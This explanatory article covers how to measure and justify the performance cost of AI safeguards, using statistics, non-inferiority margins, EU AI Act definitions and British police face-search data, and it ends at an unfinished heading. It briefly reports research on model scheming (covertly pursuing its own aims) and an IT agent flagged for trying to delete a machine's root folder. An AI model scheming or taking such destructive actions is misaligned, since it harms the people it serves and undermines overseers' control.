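# How much performance an AI safeguard costs, and how much performance the system needs

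## The argument that a safeguard would cost too much performance

A safeguard is a measure that developers or operators add to an AI system to reduce a risk. Engineers and regulators also call it a safety mitigation. Examples include a filter that stops a chatbot from giving out weapons instructions and a speed limit on a warehouse robot. Most safeguards have side effects. The filter also blocks some harmless questions, and the robot moves fewer boxes. A system's performance is how well it does the task its provider offers it for, and a safeguard's performance cost is how much lower that performance is with the safeguard than without it.

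Developers sometimes justify leaving a safeguard out by saying that it would reduce performance too much. For *The Perils of Agency* (2026), Lee, He and colleagues interviewed 35 IBM developers of AI agents, which are systems that use software tools and take several steps on their own towards a goal. The developers were hesitant about mitigations that made the product less valuable, took time from other work or conflicted with the schedule. The safeguards they did adopt, such as human oversight and limits on what an agent may do, often made the agents less autonomous and adaptable, and therefore less useful. All the developers worked at one company and had already worked on reducing risks, so the interviews cannot show how common the argument is across the industry. They do show why it arises so readily with agents, since the property that creates the risk is often the one that customers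 pay for.

### The two parts of the argument

A developer who rejects a safeguard because it would make the system perform worse is making two claims. The first is that the safeguard would reduce the system's performance by some amount. The second, which can be false even if the first is true, is that the system cannot spare that amount because its purpose requires its current level of performance.

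One of the IBM developers set a minimum of 80% for an IT agent, because errors cascade from one step to the next, and told Lee and colleagues that an agent below that level is "actively harming your system rather than helping your system". Suppose that an IT agent scores 92%, and that making it ask a person for approval before risky actions would lower its score to 86%. The agent would still be above the minimum, so the minimum gives no reason to reject the approval step. If the agent had started at 83%, the same six-point loss would have taken it to 77%, and the argument against the approval step would have held.

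A developer may have good reason to keep performance above the required level, which is the lowest level at which the system still serves its purpose acceptably. But if a safeguard would reduce only this extra performance, the developer cannot argue that it would make the system unfit for use, and has to weigh the extra performance against the harm that the safeguard would prevent.

Standard Intelligence's *Residual risk thresholds* is a page in a guide to complying with the EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation of AI systems. It covers what an organisation should record when it considers a safeguard and rejects it. An organisation that rejects a safeguard because it would reduce performance should quantify the loss and show why the system's intended purpose requires its current level of performance. If the reason is that the safeguard is too expensive, the organisation should compare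 the expense with the system's economic value and the severity of the risk. If the reason is that the safeguard is not technically feasible, it should provide evidence that somebody investigated. This is one publisher's advice on how to satisfy the Act's rule on reducing risk, and the two-part test for performance does not appear in the Act itself. For general-purpose AI, outside checks on such reasoning are limited. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), no established mechanism exists for validating developers' decisions to accept a risk before they release a system.

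The EU AI Act's *Article 3* defines a system's intended purpose as the use that the provider intends, including its context and conditions. The provider is, roughly, the organisation that develops the system and puts it on the market. The provider's own descriptions determine that purpose, including advertising, sales material, instructions for use and technical documentation. A provider therefore cannot easily advertise a tool for everybody and then defend its performance as adequate for a narrow group. Not everything a system can do is part of its purpose, so losing an ability that no user was promised is weak evidence that the system has lost performance it needs.

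Residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards are in place, is hardly ever zero. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use), gives the example of a nuclear plant. Some chance of a radiological spill remains for as long as the plant runs, and regulators, users and developers have to decide how much of it they will tolerate. The paper's AI example is a training method that OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research presented as cutting the risk of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims, from over 10% to under 1%. The developer may accept what is left as residual risk. A developer who rejects a safeguard because it would reduce performance accepts a higher residual risk to keep that performance, and the two-part test is a way to assess what the developer gained in return.

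### Four ways a safeguard acts

Some safeguards change an AI system's decision threshold without changing the model. Many systems first compute a score, such as the likelihood that a photograph shows a tumour or that two faces belong to the same person, and then flag, match, block or act if the score is above the threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more real cases but causes more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. Which direction is safer depends on the harm. A cancer tool is usually safer with a low threshold, because a missed tumour can kill. When police use a face-matching system to find suspects, a high threshold is safer for the people it scans.

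Other safeguards are filters that check a user's request or the model's answer and block it if it looks harmful. They can also block legitimate requests by mistake, which makes the system less useful to the people who made them. Another page of the Standard Intelligence guide, *Operationalising “As Far As Possible”*, uses a stricter input filter as its example of a mitigation with this kind of adverse effect.

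A developer can also change the trained model itself, usually with further training that teaches it to refuse some requests or to behave differently in risky situations. The OpenAI and Apollo Research work on scheming is an example of this approach. The performance loss is harder to find than with a filter, because the training changes the model used for every task and may make it worse at tasks unrelated to the risk.

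The remaining approach is to add physical or operational slack, so that the system normally works some distance from the point where harm becomes likely. A vehicle keeps a longer gap to the car in front, and a robot slows down when a person comes near. For software agents, adding slack may mean withholding permissions. A cybersecurity team at IBM flagged one IT agent for "trying to find and delete root folder", the folder that contains everything else on a machine. Withholding permission to delete would remove that danger, but it would also prevent the deletions that users want. Slack tends to reduce the system's speed or the range of tasks it can do, and a test that counts only wrong answers won't measure that loss.

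In practice these approaches overlap. Many filters score each request, for instance, and so have a threshold of their own.

### An invented example: triage of skin lesions

A hypothetical tool examines photographs of moles and other skin lesions and identifies people who should see a dermatologist. Of 1,000 people who use it, 20 have melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, so the base rate (the share of people who have the condition) is 2%.

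The tool now catches 18 of the 20 melanomas, so its sensitivity (the share of real cases it catches) is 90%. It also wrongly refers 196 of the 980 people without melanoma, so its false positive rate (the share of negative cases it wrongly flags) is 20%. The provider is considering lowering the decision threshold as a safeguard against missed cancers. The tool would then catch 19 melanomas and wrongly refer 294 people.

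| Measure | Present threshold | Lower threshold | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanomas caught, of 20 | 18 | 19 | +1 |
| People wrongly referred, of 980 | 196 | 294 | +98 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 95% | +5 points |
| False positive rate | 20% | 30% | +10 points |
| Precision (share of referred people who have melanoma) | 8.4% | 6.1% | −2.3 points |
| Balanced accuracy | 85% | 82.5% | −2.5 points |
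| Accuracy | 80.2% | 70.5% | −9.7 points |

In machine learning, accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct. At the present threshold, the tool correctly classifies 18 people with melanoma and 784 without it, or 802 in 1,000. At the lower threshold, it correctly classifies 19 with melanoma and 686 without it, or 705 in 1,000. A provider who wanted to reject the safeguard could truthfully report that it lowers accuracy by almost ten percentage points, even though it finds one more cancer.

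The fall is so large because accuracy counts every error alike. One melanoma found adds one correct decision, and 98 needless referrals take away 98. The base rate does the rest, as the formula shows:

accuracy = sensitivity × base rate + (1 − false positive rate) × (1 − base rate)

At a base rate of 2%, people without melanoma account for 98% of the weight in the accuracy calculation. In a specialist clinic where 80% of patients have melanoma, the lower threshold would raise the same tool's accuracy from 88% to 90%, assuming the sensitivity and false positive rate at each threshold stayed the same. With these rates, the safeguard goes from reducing accuracy to increasing it once more than two thirds of patients have melanoma.

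A tool that never referred anyone would beat both versions, with an accuracy of 98%. Davenport, in *Natural Language Processing, Standardisation, and the EU AI Act*, makes the same point with a cancer that affects 1% of people. A test that always answers "no cancer" is wrong 1% of the time, which makes it more accurate than a test that finds every cancer but also flags 2% of healthy people, and so is wrong 1.98% of the time. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, cite a skin cancer app that claims "99.8% accuracy", and point out that an app that never detected melanoma could score about as well across the general population. A simple precaution is to compute the score of a system that never flags anyone and print it beside the real one. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, recommends such trivial baselines in its *Accuracy guideline* (2025)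 to help readers interpret a metric, though never as the only comparison.

More sophisticated measures also give different results for how much performance the safeguard loses. Balanced accuracy averages the share of melanomas caught and the share of other people correctly left alone, so it gives the two groups equal weight however rare the disease is. It still falls by 2.5 points. Another common measure, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that the tool gives a randomly chosen melanoma a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless lesion. It stays the same because the safeguard changes only the threshold, not the scores. The provider can therefore describe the same safeguard as a heavy loss, a slight loss, no loss or, if it uses sensitivity, a gain of five points.

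Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues call such choices "techno-normative", because a measure of performance contains a judgement about which errors matter more. One remedy they discuss is to multiply the penalty for one kind of error by a factor that expresses its importance. They warn that this is contentious too, since it assumes that a patient's death can be weighed against the efficiency of a health service. They see an advantage in reporting the measures separately, since a combined score makes the judgement harder for an outsider to find. For the triage tool, that would mean reporting sensitivity with either precision or the false positive rate. Each of the 98 extra referrals may still bring an unnecessary examination and some days of worry, so their number should be reported too, for readers to compare with the melanoma.

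### What the EU AI Act means by accuracy and performance

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy". The high-risk category covers certain regulated products and listed uses in fields such as education and law enforcement. Accuracy in the Act means how well a system can do the task its designers built it for, and the share of correct answers is only one possible measure of that. The Act defines performance as "the ability of an AI system to achieve its intended purpose".

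The EU AI Act defines performance but does not clearly define accuracy, as Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) observe in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*. The broad reading of accuracy used here comes from the *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), in which the European Commission asks the European standards bodies to write technical standards for high-risk systems and not to confuse accuracy with "statistical accuracy". In early 2022, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) had complained about the draft Act that a cancer system could score high on accuracy while missing a fatal number of cases. The Act's *Recital 74* supports the broad reading because it ties the appropriate level of accuracy to the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art.

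On that reading, whether the triage tool's fall from 80.2% to 70.5% is a fall in accuracy in the Act's sense depends on what the provider offers the tool for. The lower threshold may well improve accuracy if the tool is meant to get melanomas in front of a dermatologist, but it reduces accuracy if the provider sells the tool to clinics to spare them needless appointments. Frohnapfel and colleagues similarly contrast the developer of a skin cancer predictor, who might concentrate on avoiding missed cases, with the developer of a tool that filters job applications, who would look hardest at disadvantage to protected groups.

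A tool like the invented one would probably count as high-risk because it is a medical device. Article 15 applies from 2 August 2028 to high-risk products of that kind and from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists separately. The Act gives no figure for an appropriate level, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found no adopted standard, guideline or court decision that supplies one. They expect the coming standards to prescribe procedures and leave the hard choices to providers. A provider will have to choose the measures, justify them in the technical documentation and defend the level the system reaches.

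## Measuring the loss by testing with and without the safeguard

To measure how much a safeguard reduces performance, a developer has to run the same system on the same cases with and without it. The model version, its instructions and the people who check its answers should stay the same, because a change in any of them may cause the difference in results. Many researchers only compare two averages. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles about benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

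### Fixing the measures and the margin in advance

Before anyone sees a result, the team should write down which measures it will use and the largest loss it will accept on each, which statisticians call the non-inferiority margin. A team that picks its measures afterwards can pick the ones that support the conclusion it wants. For example, the triage tool's lower threshold reduced performance by almost ten points on one measure and not at all on another. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) strongly discourages setting or changing a margin afterwards, because it is hard to show convincingly that the results did not influence the choice. In *Measure*, a set of suggestions, the US standards institute NIST advises developers to record the measures they considered and did not use, which makes it easier to spot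 measures chosen to suit the results.

A team should measure a safeguard's performance loss on different cases from those it used to adjust the safeguard. If engineers try twenty settings of a filter and keep the one with the smallest loss on the test cases, part of that setting's lead is luck, and its loss on new cases will usually be larger. *BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, 2026) measured how often such luck misleads people who update models. When any change with a better validation score was accepted, between 12.5% and 25.6% of the accepted changes brought no improvement on separate data. Among changes that had seemed to gain half a point or less, 38% to 64% brought no improvement. The study tested conventional classifiers such as decision trees, but the mechanism doesn't depend on the kind of model.

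The same bias can also exaggerate the loss. If a developer spends months tuning the unprotected system on the test cases and then adds the safeguard in an afternoon, some of the measured loss may come from the lack of tuning rather than from the safeguard.

### Running both versions on the same cases

Suppose the provider of the triage tool considers another safeguard, retraining the model on poor phone photographs so that it misses fewer melanomas. The provider worries that the retrained version will raise more false alarms, so its team runs both versions on 2,000 photographs of harmless lesions. The original correctly clears 1,600 of them. The retrained version refers 50 of those 1,600 but clears 30 that the original wrongly referred, so it clears 1,580 in total.

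With *b* cases lost, *c* gained and *n* in all:

loss = (b − c) / n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

The standard error shows how much the measured loss typically differs from the true loss because of the particular cases sampled. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the measured loss to 1.96 above it. If the team repeated the test many times with new samples, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true loss.

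The formula comes from scoring each case 1 if the safeguard loses it, −1 if the safeguard gains it and 0 if nothing changes. The average score is (b − c)/n and the average squared score is (b + c)/n. The variance is the average square minus the square of the average, and dividing it by n and taking the square root gives the standard error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the general form of this calculation for comparing language models. When answers are simply right or wrong, the general form reduces to the formula above, apart from a negligible correction.

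The loss for the retrained tool is 20/2,000, or 1.0 percentage point. The standard error is √79.8/2,000, or 0.45 points, so the interval runs from 0.1 to 1.9 points. If the team had tested each version on its own sample of 2,000 photographs and found the same 80% and 79%, the interval would have run from −1.5 to 3.5 points. Testing both versions on the same photographs removes most of the noise that comes from some photographs being harder than others.

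Pairing can also save expert labour. If both versions give the same answer, the case adds nothing to the difference between them, whatever the true diagnosis. Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, therefore has experts label only the cases on which the versions disagree. Lowering the triage tool's threshold changes the answer for 99 of 1,000 people, and a dermatologist who diagnosed only those 99 could establish that accuracy falls by 9.7 points. To work out the change in sensitivity, the provider would also need the total number of melanomas. If the share of cases on which the versions disagree is smaller than the margin, the loss cannot exceed the margin and no labels are needed. Balachandran's tests that did need labels needed a median of 327, compared with 2,906 when cases were labelled regardless of disagreement. The method's guarantees don't extend to open-ended text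 that a judge grades.

A language model may answer the same question differently each time, so Miller suggests asking each question several times and averaging the scores. In one of Miller's examples, asking twice instead of once reduces the variance by a third, and asking four times reduces it by half. Lowering the model's randomness setting just to get steadier results is a mistake, because it changes the behaviour being tested. A test set with five questions about each passage, or five photographs of each patient, contains less independent information than one with the same number of unrelated cases. On one reading benchmark, accounting for this tripled the standard error.

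A team can check how much of the change is noise by running the unprotected system twice and comparing the answers. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of compressed models, reruns the original model with the cases in a different order and in batches of different sizes to count the answers that change without compression. If 30 answers in 2,000 change between two runs of the unprotected system, a safeguard that appears to change 35 probably has very little effect.

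### Showing that a loss is small enough

Now suppose that the team had tested only 200 photographs and found 5 lost and 3 gained. The measured loss is again 1.0 point.

| Photographs | Lost | Gained | Loss, in points | 95% interval | Statistically significant? | Within a 2-point margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 50 | 30 | 1.0 | 0.1 to 1.9 | Yes | Yes |
| 200 | 5 | 3 | 1.0 | −1.8 to 3.8 | No | Not shown |

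By the usual convention, a result is statistically significant if its 95% interval excludes zero. A report that gave only significance would describe a loss in the larger test and no significant loss in the smaller one, and a hurried reader would find the smaller test more reassuring. But as *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) puts it, "Failure to detect a difference is not equivalence." The smaller test used so few photographs that the true loss could be nearly four points. A split at least as uneven as five to three turns up in about 73% of runs of eight coin tosses, so the smaller test could hardly have detected a loss.

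Non-inferiority testing starts from the opposite assumption, that the new version is worse than the old one by at least the margin. The FDA, the US medicines regulator, explains the method for new drugs in its guidance *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016). A trial rules out the starting assumption, and so succeeds, if the entire 95% interval for the loss lies below the margin. A drug can therefore be measurably worse than the old one and still pass, as the retrained triage tool does in the larger test.

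Likewise, a developer should reject a safeguard for losing too much performance only if the entire interval is above the margin. If the interval includes the margin, as in the smaller test, the developer hasn't shown whether the loss is acceptable or too large, and needs to test more cases.

The number of test cases needed depends on how close the true loss is to the margin. Suppose the safeguard changes 4% of answers and the margin is 2 points. An adaptation of Miller's sample-size formula gives about 800 cases for an 80% chance of success if the true loss is zero, and about 3,100 if it is one point. With a true loss of one point, the provider's test on 2,000 photographs would have had only about a 60% chance of success.

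Careless testing tends to make two versions look alike, which helps someone who is trying to prove that a loss is small, though it usually hinders someone who is trying to prove a difference. The FDA warns about this at length. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if only 10% of patients in a drug trial take the other group's treatment, the chance of wrongly declaring a drug non-inferior can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. A configuration error that switched a filter off for a tenth of the test cases could mislead a developer in the same way, as could a test that is too easy for either version to fail. One precaution is to include a deliberately worsened version and confirm that the test detects the damage. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a method that includes checks of this kind and also compares a model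 against itself.

### What justifies a margin

The FDA distinguishes two margins. The wider one is the existing drug's entire benefit over a placebo, because a new drug that lost more than this might do nothing. The narrower one is the largest loss that doctors would accept. When the FDA assessed reteplase, a clot-dissolving drug for heart attacks, earlier trials suggested that the existing drug reduced the death rate by 2.6 percentage points, or by at least 2.1 on a cautious estimate. Doctors judged that a new drug should keep at least half of the cautious estimate, so the trial had to rule out an increase in the death rate of 1.05 points. The trial ruled this out, and reteplase reached the market.

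For a safeguard, a comparable ceiling is the gap between the system's present performance and the level its purpose requires. The IT agent scores 92% and needs 80%, but that doesn't make a 12-point loss acceptable. The European Medicines Agency similarly says that losing a large part of a drug's effect isn't acceptable just because the existing drug works very well. The margin should be based on how the loss would affect people. For the triage tool, a two-point loss means about 20 more needless referrals for every 1,000 people who use it, and the provider could defend that figure by showing that the clinics have enough appointments for the extra referrals.

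Some recent AI papers do give reasons for their margins. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) compares compressed models that write code and uses a margin of 3 points. Moving from a model with 3 billion parameters to one with 7 billion raised scores by at least 5.2 points, so the permitted loss is smaller than the gain from the next size up. The paper also reports that its verdicts would be the same for any margin from 2.6 to 3.1 points, a useful check that few people run. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), which compares methods for automated decisions, uses 2 points, partly because its paired comparisons cannot detect a smaller difference. This comes close to a practice that the European Medicines Agency rejects. If a test of feasible size cannot rule out a loss that matters, the agency wants researchers to say so rather than widen the margin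 until the test can succeed. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* does add that users should choose a smaller margin if a wrong action would be much worse for them than a review.

Copying a margin from other people's tests does little to justify it. Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, collected the margins of 174 medical trials. The median for yes-or-no outcomes was 10 percentage points. They then simulated the trials, assuming that 69% of the new treatments were worse than the old ones. In the median trial, a treatment that passed still had a 56% chance of being worse. The 56% figure depends on that assumption, but it suggests that many margins are too wide to filter out many of the worse treatments.

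Most systems need a margin for more than one measure. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, propose accepting an update if it is non-inferior on every measure and better on at least one. The triage tool's lower threshold would pass only if the provider had decided beforehand to tolerate a ten-point rise in the false positive rate.

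If a safeguard's protection is untested, its developer should measure the performance loss against an ordinary margin, even if the safeguard is expected to make the system safer. In drug trials, the FDA accepts a wider margin if researchers have shown that the new drug has an important advantage, for example in safety. The European Medicines Agency is stricter. It does not let researchers widen the margin for advantages that they only assume when planning a trial, and it weighs those advantages later, once the trial has demonstrated them. The history of dissolving stents supports the stricter rule. Engineers designed these supports for narrowed arteries to cause fewer late blood clots and to shorten the period in which patients need anti-clotting drugs. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins* recounts later studies in which such expected benefits failed to appear or the new stents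 did worse than the old ones. A filter that nobody has tested against harmful requests may also fail to provide the protection its developer expects, so the developer should measure that protection separately from the performance loss.

### Changed answers behind an unchanged average

If retraining had made the triage tool wrong on 100 photographs it previously got right, and right on 100 it previously got wrong, the measured loss would have been zero, with an interval from −1.4 to 1.4 points. The tool would have passed the test, although one person in ten would have received a different result.

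In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) studied language models compressed by storing their numbers less precisely. Across six compression methods and seven sets of questions, accuracy stayed within two points of the original. But with five of the six methods, many answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, up to 13.6% of them.

The gains closely match the losses, even though a multiple-choice question has more wrong options than right ones. Dutta and colleagues' explanation is that a small disturbance changes an answer mostly when the model's top two options are nearly tied, and near-ties are more common when the model is wrong. In one large model, compression changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones. With four options, a wrong answer that changes has at least a one-in-three chance of becoming right, so the gains and losses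 roughly cancel.

Dutta and colleagues found that the compressed models with many changed answers on multiple-choice tests were significantly worse than the originals in open-ended conversation. But a compressed model should behave like the original, whereas a safeguard is meant to change some answers, so the number of changes is a poor measure of how much performance the safeguard loses. The team has to look through the changed cases and separate the changes it wanted from the side effects. This review matters most for safeguards that retrain the model. Lowering the triage tool's threshold can only add referrals, so the tool will still catch every melanoma it used to catch, but a retrained model may find two new melanomas and miss two that it used to find.

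### Subgroups and real conditions of use

Suppose that 200 of the 2,000 photographs show darker skin, and that 14 of the 50 losses and 4 of the 30 gains are among them. In that group the loss is 5.0 points, with an interval from 0.9 to 9.1. Among the other 1,800 photographs it is 0.6 points. The overall loss of 1.0 point falls within the 2-point margin because the group that loses most is small.

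NIST recommends breaking results down by characteristics such as race, age, gender and region. Similarly, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document accuracy for relevant groups as well as overall. The team should name the groups before the test. With twenty groups and a 95% interval for each, about one interval will miss the true loss by chance, and a developer who wants to reject the safeguard could use that result to justify doing so. Small groups also produce wide intervals, so the provider would need to collect more photographs of darker skin to tell whether the loss there is closer to one point or nine.

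The test cases also have to resemble those the system will meet in use. Suppose a safeguard makes the triage tool decline to judge blurred photographs. In a test on photographs from a clinic, where 1% are blurred, the safeguard would barely reduce performance. If 15% of the photographs that people take at home are blurred, the tool would turn away about one user in seven. A test set full of unusually difficult cases would overstate the loss, and the team would have to weight the results by how common such cases are in real use.

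A realistic sample contains few cases of a rare condition, so it gives an imprecise estimate of sensitivity. With only 20 melanomas among 1,000 users, the lower threshold's five-point gain in sensitivity has an interval from −4.6 to 14.6 points, and even that is rough because only one case changed. The provider would need about 20,000 users to get 400 melanomas. In practice it would probably add melanomas from hospital archives, measure sensitivity and the false positive rate separately, and combine them using the real base rate. But archived melanomas may be more advanced than those people photograph at home, and so easier to recognise.

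### Several safeguards at once

If a developer adds five safeguards in a year and each lowers performance by 1.5 points, every one passes a 2-point margin when compared with the previous version, but the system ends the year 7.5 points worse. Drug researchers call this gradual decline bio-creep. It can happen when each new drug only has to be almost as good as the last. Feng and colleagues simulated it for updates to medical AI and found that it occurred regularly under simple approval rules.

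The obvious remedy is to compare every version with the same original. If the developer later needs a new reference version, *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends testing it against the old one, so that the total permitted loss stays explicit. Chance errors still accumulate. A single test at the usual standard has up to a 2.5% chance of passing a version whose true loss is as large as the margin. Twenty independent tests of such versions have about a 40% chance of passing at least one. Feng and colleagues therefore also tried rules that divide the permitted error across the whole series of tests. These rules limited the decline without blocking many good updates.

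Testing each safeguard separately and adding up the losses can give the wrong total, because safeguards interact. Suppose the triage tool's lower threshold causes 98 needless referrals, and sending every blurred photograph to a dermatologist causes 60. If 40 people are in both groups, the two safeguards together cause 118, not 158. The combined loss can also be larger than the sum. Suppose an agent abandons any action that takes longer than 30 seconds, and each of two safety checks takes 20 seconds. Neither check alone harms performance, but together they take 40 seconds, so the agent abandons every action. Medicine has the same difficulty. The FDA notes that ACE inhibitors, a class of heart drug, were shown to work before doctors routinely prescribed certain other heart drugs, and that nobody knows whether they would have the same effect when added to those newer treatments.

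With two safeguards, a team can test all four combinations: neither, each one alone, and both. With ten, there are 1,024 combinations. A workable compromise is to test 12 versions of the system: one with no safeguards, one with all ten, and ten that each leave out a different safeguard. These tests can miss losses that safeguards share. If two filters block the same 3% of legitimate requests, removing only one doesn't improve performance, so each seems to have no effect even though together they lower performance by three percentage points.

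### Delay, computing, staff time and undecided cases

A safeguard can make a system less useful by slowing it down, even if the answers are as good as before. Feng and colleagues describe ContaCT, a tool that looks for blocked blood vessels in brain scans and alerts a specialist. Its maker reported its sensitivity, its specificity (the share of negative cases that the tool correctly leaves alone), and how much sooner the specialist heard about the patient. A safeguard that made the tool examine each scan twice might not change either percentage, but it could delay the alert. The team should report the slowest cases as well as the average, since a check that is usually instant but occasionally takes ten minutes may be unacceptable in an emergency.

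Computing use is easiest to compare per successful task. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* divides the energy a model uses by the number of problems it solves, so energy used on failures counts too. If a safeguard raises energy use by 10% and lowers the success rate from 80% to 72%, the energy per solved task rises by 22%. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* counts human reviews, retraining, processor time and model runs separately from each other and from accuracy. For the triage tool, the largest burden is probably staff time. At 15 minutes each, 98 needless referrals take up more than 24 hours of dermatologists' time for every 1,000 users.

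A safeguard can look better than it is when accuracy is measured only on the cases the system decides. Suppose a system gets 900 of 1,000 cases right, and a safeguard makes it pass the 100 least certain cases to a person. The system would have got 60 of those right. It now gets 840 of the remaining 900 right, so its measured accuracy rises from 90% to 93.3%, even though it completes 60 fewer cases correctly and somebody has 100 more to deal with. Drug trials have a similar problem, so the European Medicines Agency expects them to analyse practically all the patients who entered, not just those who followed the plan. For an AI system, the team should report how many cases were right, wrong and undecided, and what happened to the undecided ones. An undecided case that a person settles quickly and correctly mainly takes up that person's time, while one that nobody settles is a failure to do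 the task.

Measurements of the loss need error bars as well. In repeated runs for the study of code-writing models, energy use varied by a factor of up to 1.24 when other programs were running on the computer. The paper therefore highlights a difference in energy only if it would remain after a shift of at least 40% or if repeated paired measurements support it. A developer who tested a filter once, on a busy machine, and measured a 15% slowdown would not yet know whether the filter caused it.

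## Stricter thresholds, and the case of British police face searches

A developer can measure how much performance a stricter decision threshold would lose before adopting it. Moving the threshold doesn't change the scores, so one run on cases with known answers is enough. The developer then sorts the cases by score and counts how many positive and negative cases lie above each possible threshold.

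The ROC curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every threshold. The two settings of the invented triage tool are two points on such a curve, and moving from the higher threshold to the lower one catches one more melanoma but adds 98 needless referrals. Suppose the last of the 20 melanomas is pale and scores lower than half of the harmless lesions. To catch it, the tool would have to refer 490 people without melanoma. That is 196 more than at the lower threshold, twice the increase needed to catch the previous melanoma. A provider could therefore be wrong that the first reduction in the threshold would overwhelm the clinics, even if a further reduction to catch the last melanoma would.

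A curve applies only to the system version and kind of input tested. The triage tool could have a different curve for blurrier photographs.

### Passing uncertain cases to a person

Some systems decide only the cases they are confident about and pass the rest to a person. Researchers call this selective classification. The threshold applies to the system's confidence, and the useful curve plots the error rate among the cases the system decides against the share of all cases it decides. The figures below extend the earlier example of a system that gets 900 of 1,000 cases right.

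| Share decided | Passed to a person | Errors among decided cases | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 100 | 10.0% |
| 90% | 100 | 60 | 6.7% |
| 80% | 200 | 36 | 4.5% |
| 70% | 300 | 21 | 3.0% |
| 60% | 400 | 15 | 2.5% |

Passing the 100 least certain cases to a person removes 40 errors, but going from 300 cases to 400 removes only six. If the person gets one in ten of these cases wrong, that last step adds ten human errors, more than it removes. Passing on 300 cases gives the lowest total, 51 errors.

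The error rate falls only if the system tends to be less confident when it is wrong. If its confidence were unrelated to its errors, every hundred cases passed on would contain about ten errors, and the rate would stay at 10% however many cases people took over. A flat curve is therefore a good reason to reject this safeguard, because it would use up staff time without making the system's own decisions more reliable.

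### The laboratory test of the police algorithm

British police use a face search in which people make every decision, and the threshold determines whether a search gives them any faces to look at. An officer submits a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from a security camera or a doorbell. An algorithm made by the company Cognitec compares it with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database, which forces across the UK share, and returns the most similar faces. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, reports in its *Summary* (2025) of tests on the algorithm that forces run about 25,000 of these searches a month.

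For *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, ran the algorithm on photographs of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets. The test database held about 180,000 images, nearly all real custody photographs, split roughly equally between men and women and among Asian, Black and white people. In 3,513 searches, the database included a photograph of the volunteer, and the laboratory counted how often the algorithm returned it. In another 3,914 searches, the database had no photograph of the volunteer, so any face returned was a false positive.

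| Threshold | True matches returned | False positives, everyone | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

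On these photographs, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 would lose 0.8 points of true matches and remove more than nine tenths of the false positives. Raising it again to 0.85 would lose another 1.6 points and remove more than nine tenths of the remaining false positives. Going from 0.85 to 0.90 is a much worse trade-off, because it would lose 5.5 points of true matches to remove the last 0.2 points of false positives.

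The Home Office told the public that, at the setting police use, the algorithm returns the right person in over 99% of searches if that person is in the database. The laboratory's figures suggest that this setting is a threshold of about 0.80 or lower. It is hard to tell from the match rate which of these thresholds police use, although the false positive rate is twelve times as high at 0.70 as at 0.80. The Home Office said only that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly include some demographic groups "in a limited set of circumstances".

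Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 shrinks the gap between Black and white people from 39 percentage points to about 5, but increases the ratio from about four to one to more than a hundred to one. The larger ratio is very imprecise because the 0.04% for white people corresponds to about one false match in the whole test. The gap itself is not in doubt, since chance alone would produce one this large less than once in a thousand tests.

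A false match in these searches harms someone whose custody photograph resembles the person the police are looking for, and who is usually from the same demographic group. The National Physical Laboratory therefore also estimated who would appear as the top wrong candidate if the people in the submitted pictures had the same demographic make-up as those arrested in England and Wales. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women would make up 9% of those candidates but about 1% of the arrests used in the estimate. Asian men would make up 27% of the candidates, compared with 7% of arrests.

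Stricter settings bring a different disparity, in missed matches. At 0.90, where nobody was falsely matched, the algorithm returned 97.9% of true matches for Asian volunteers, 91.3% for white volunteers and 86.9% for Black volunteers. A missed match doesn't put an innocent person under suspicion, but it may leave a crime unsolved, which matters to the victims. At 0.85 both disparities were small. The true match rates for Black and white volunteers were almost equal, and there were too few false positives for the laboratory to establish a difference between groups.

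### The higher threshold of 2024

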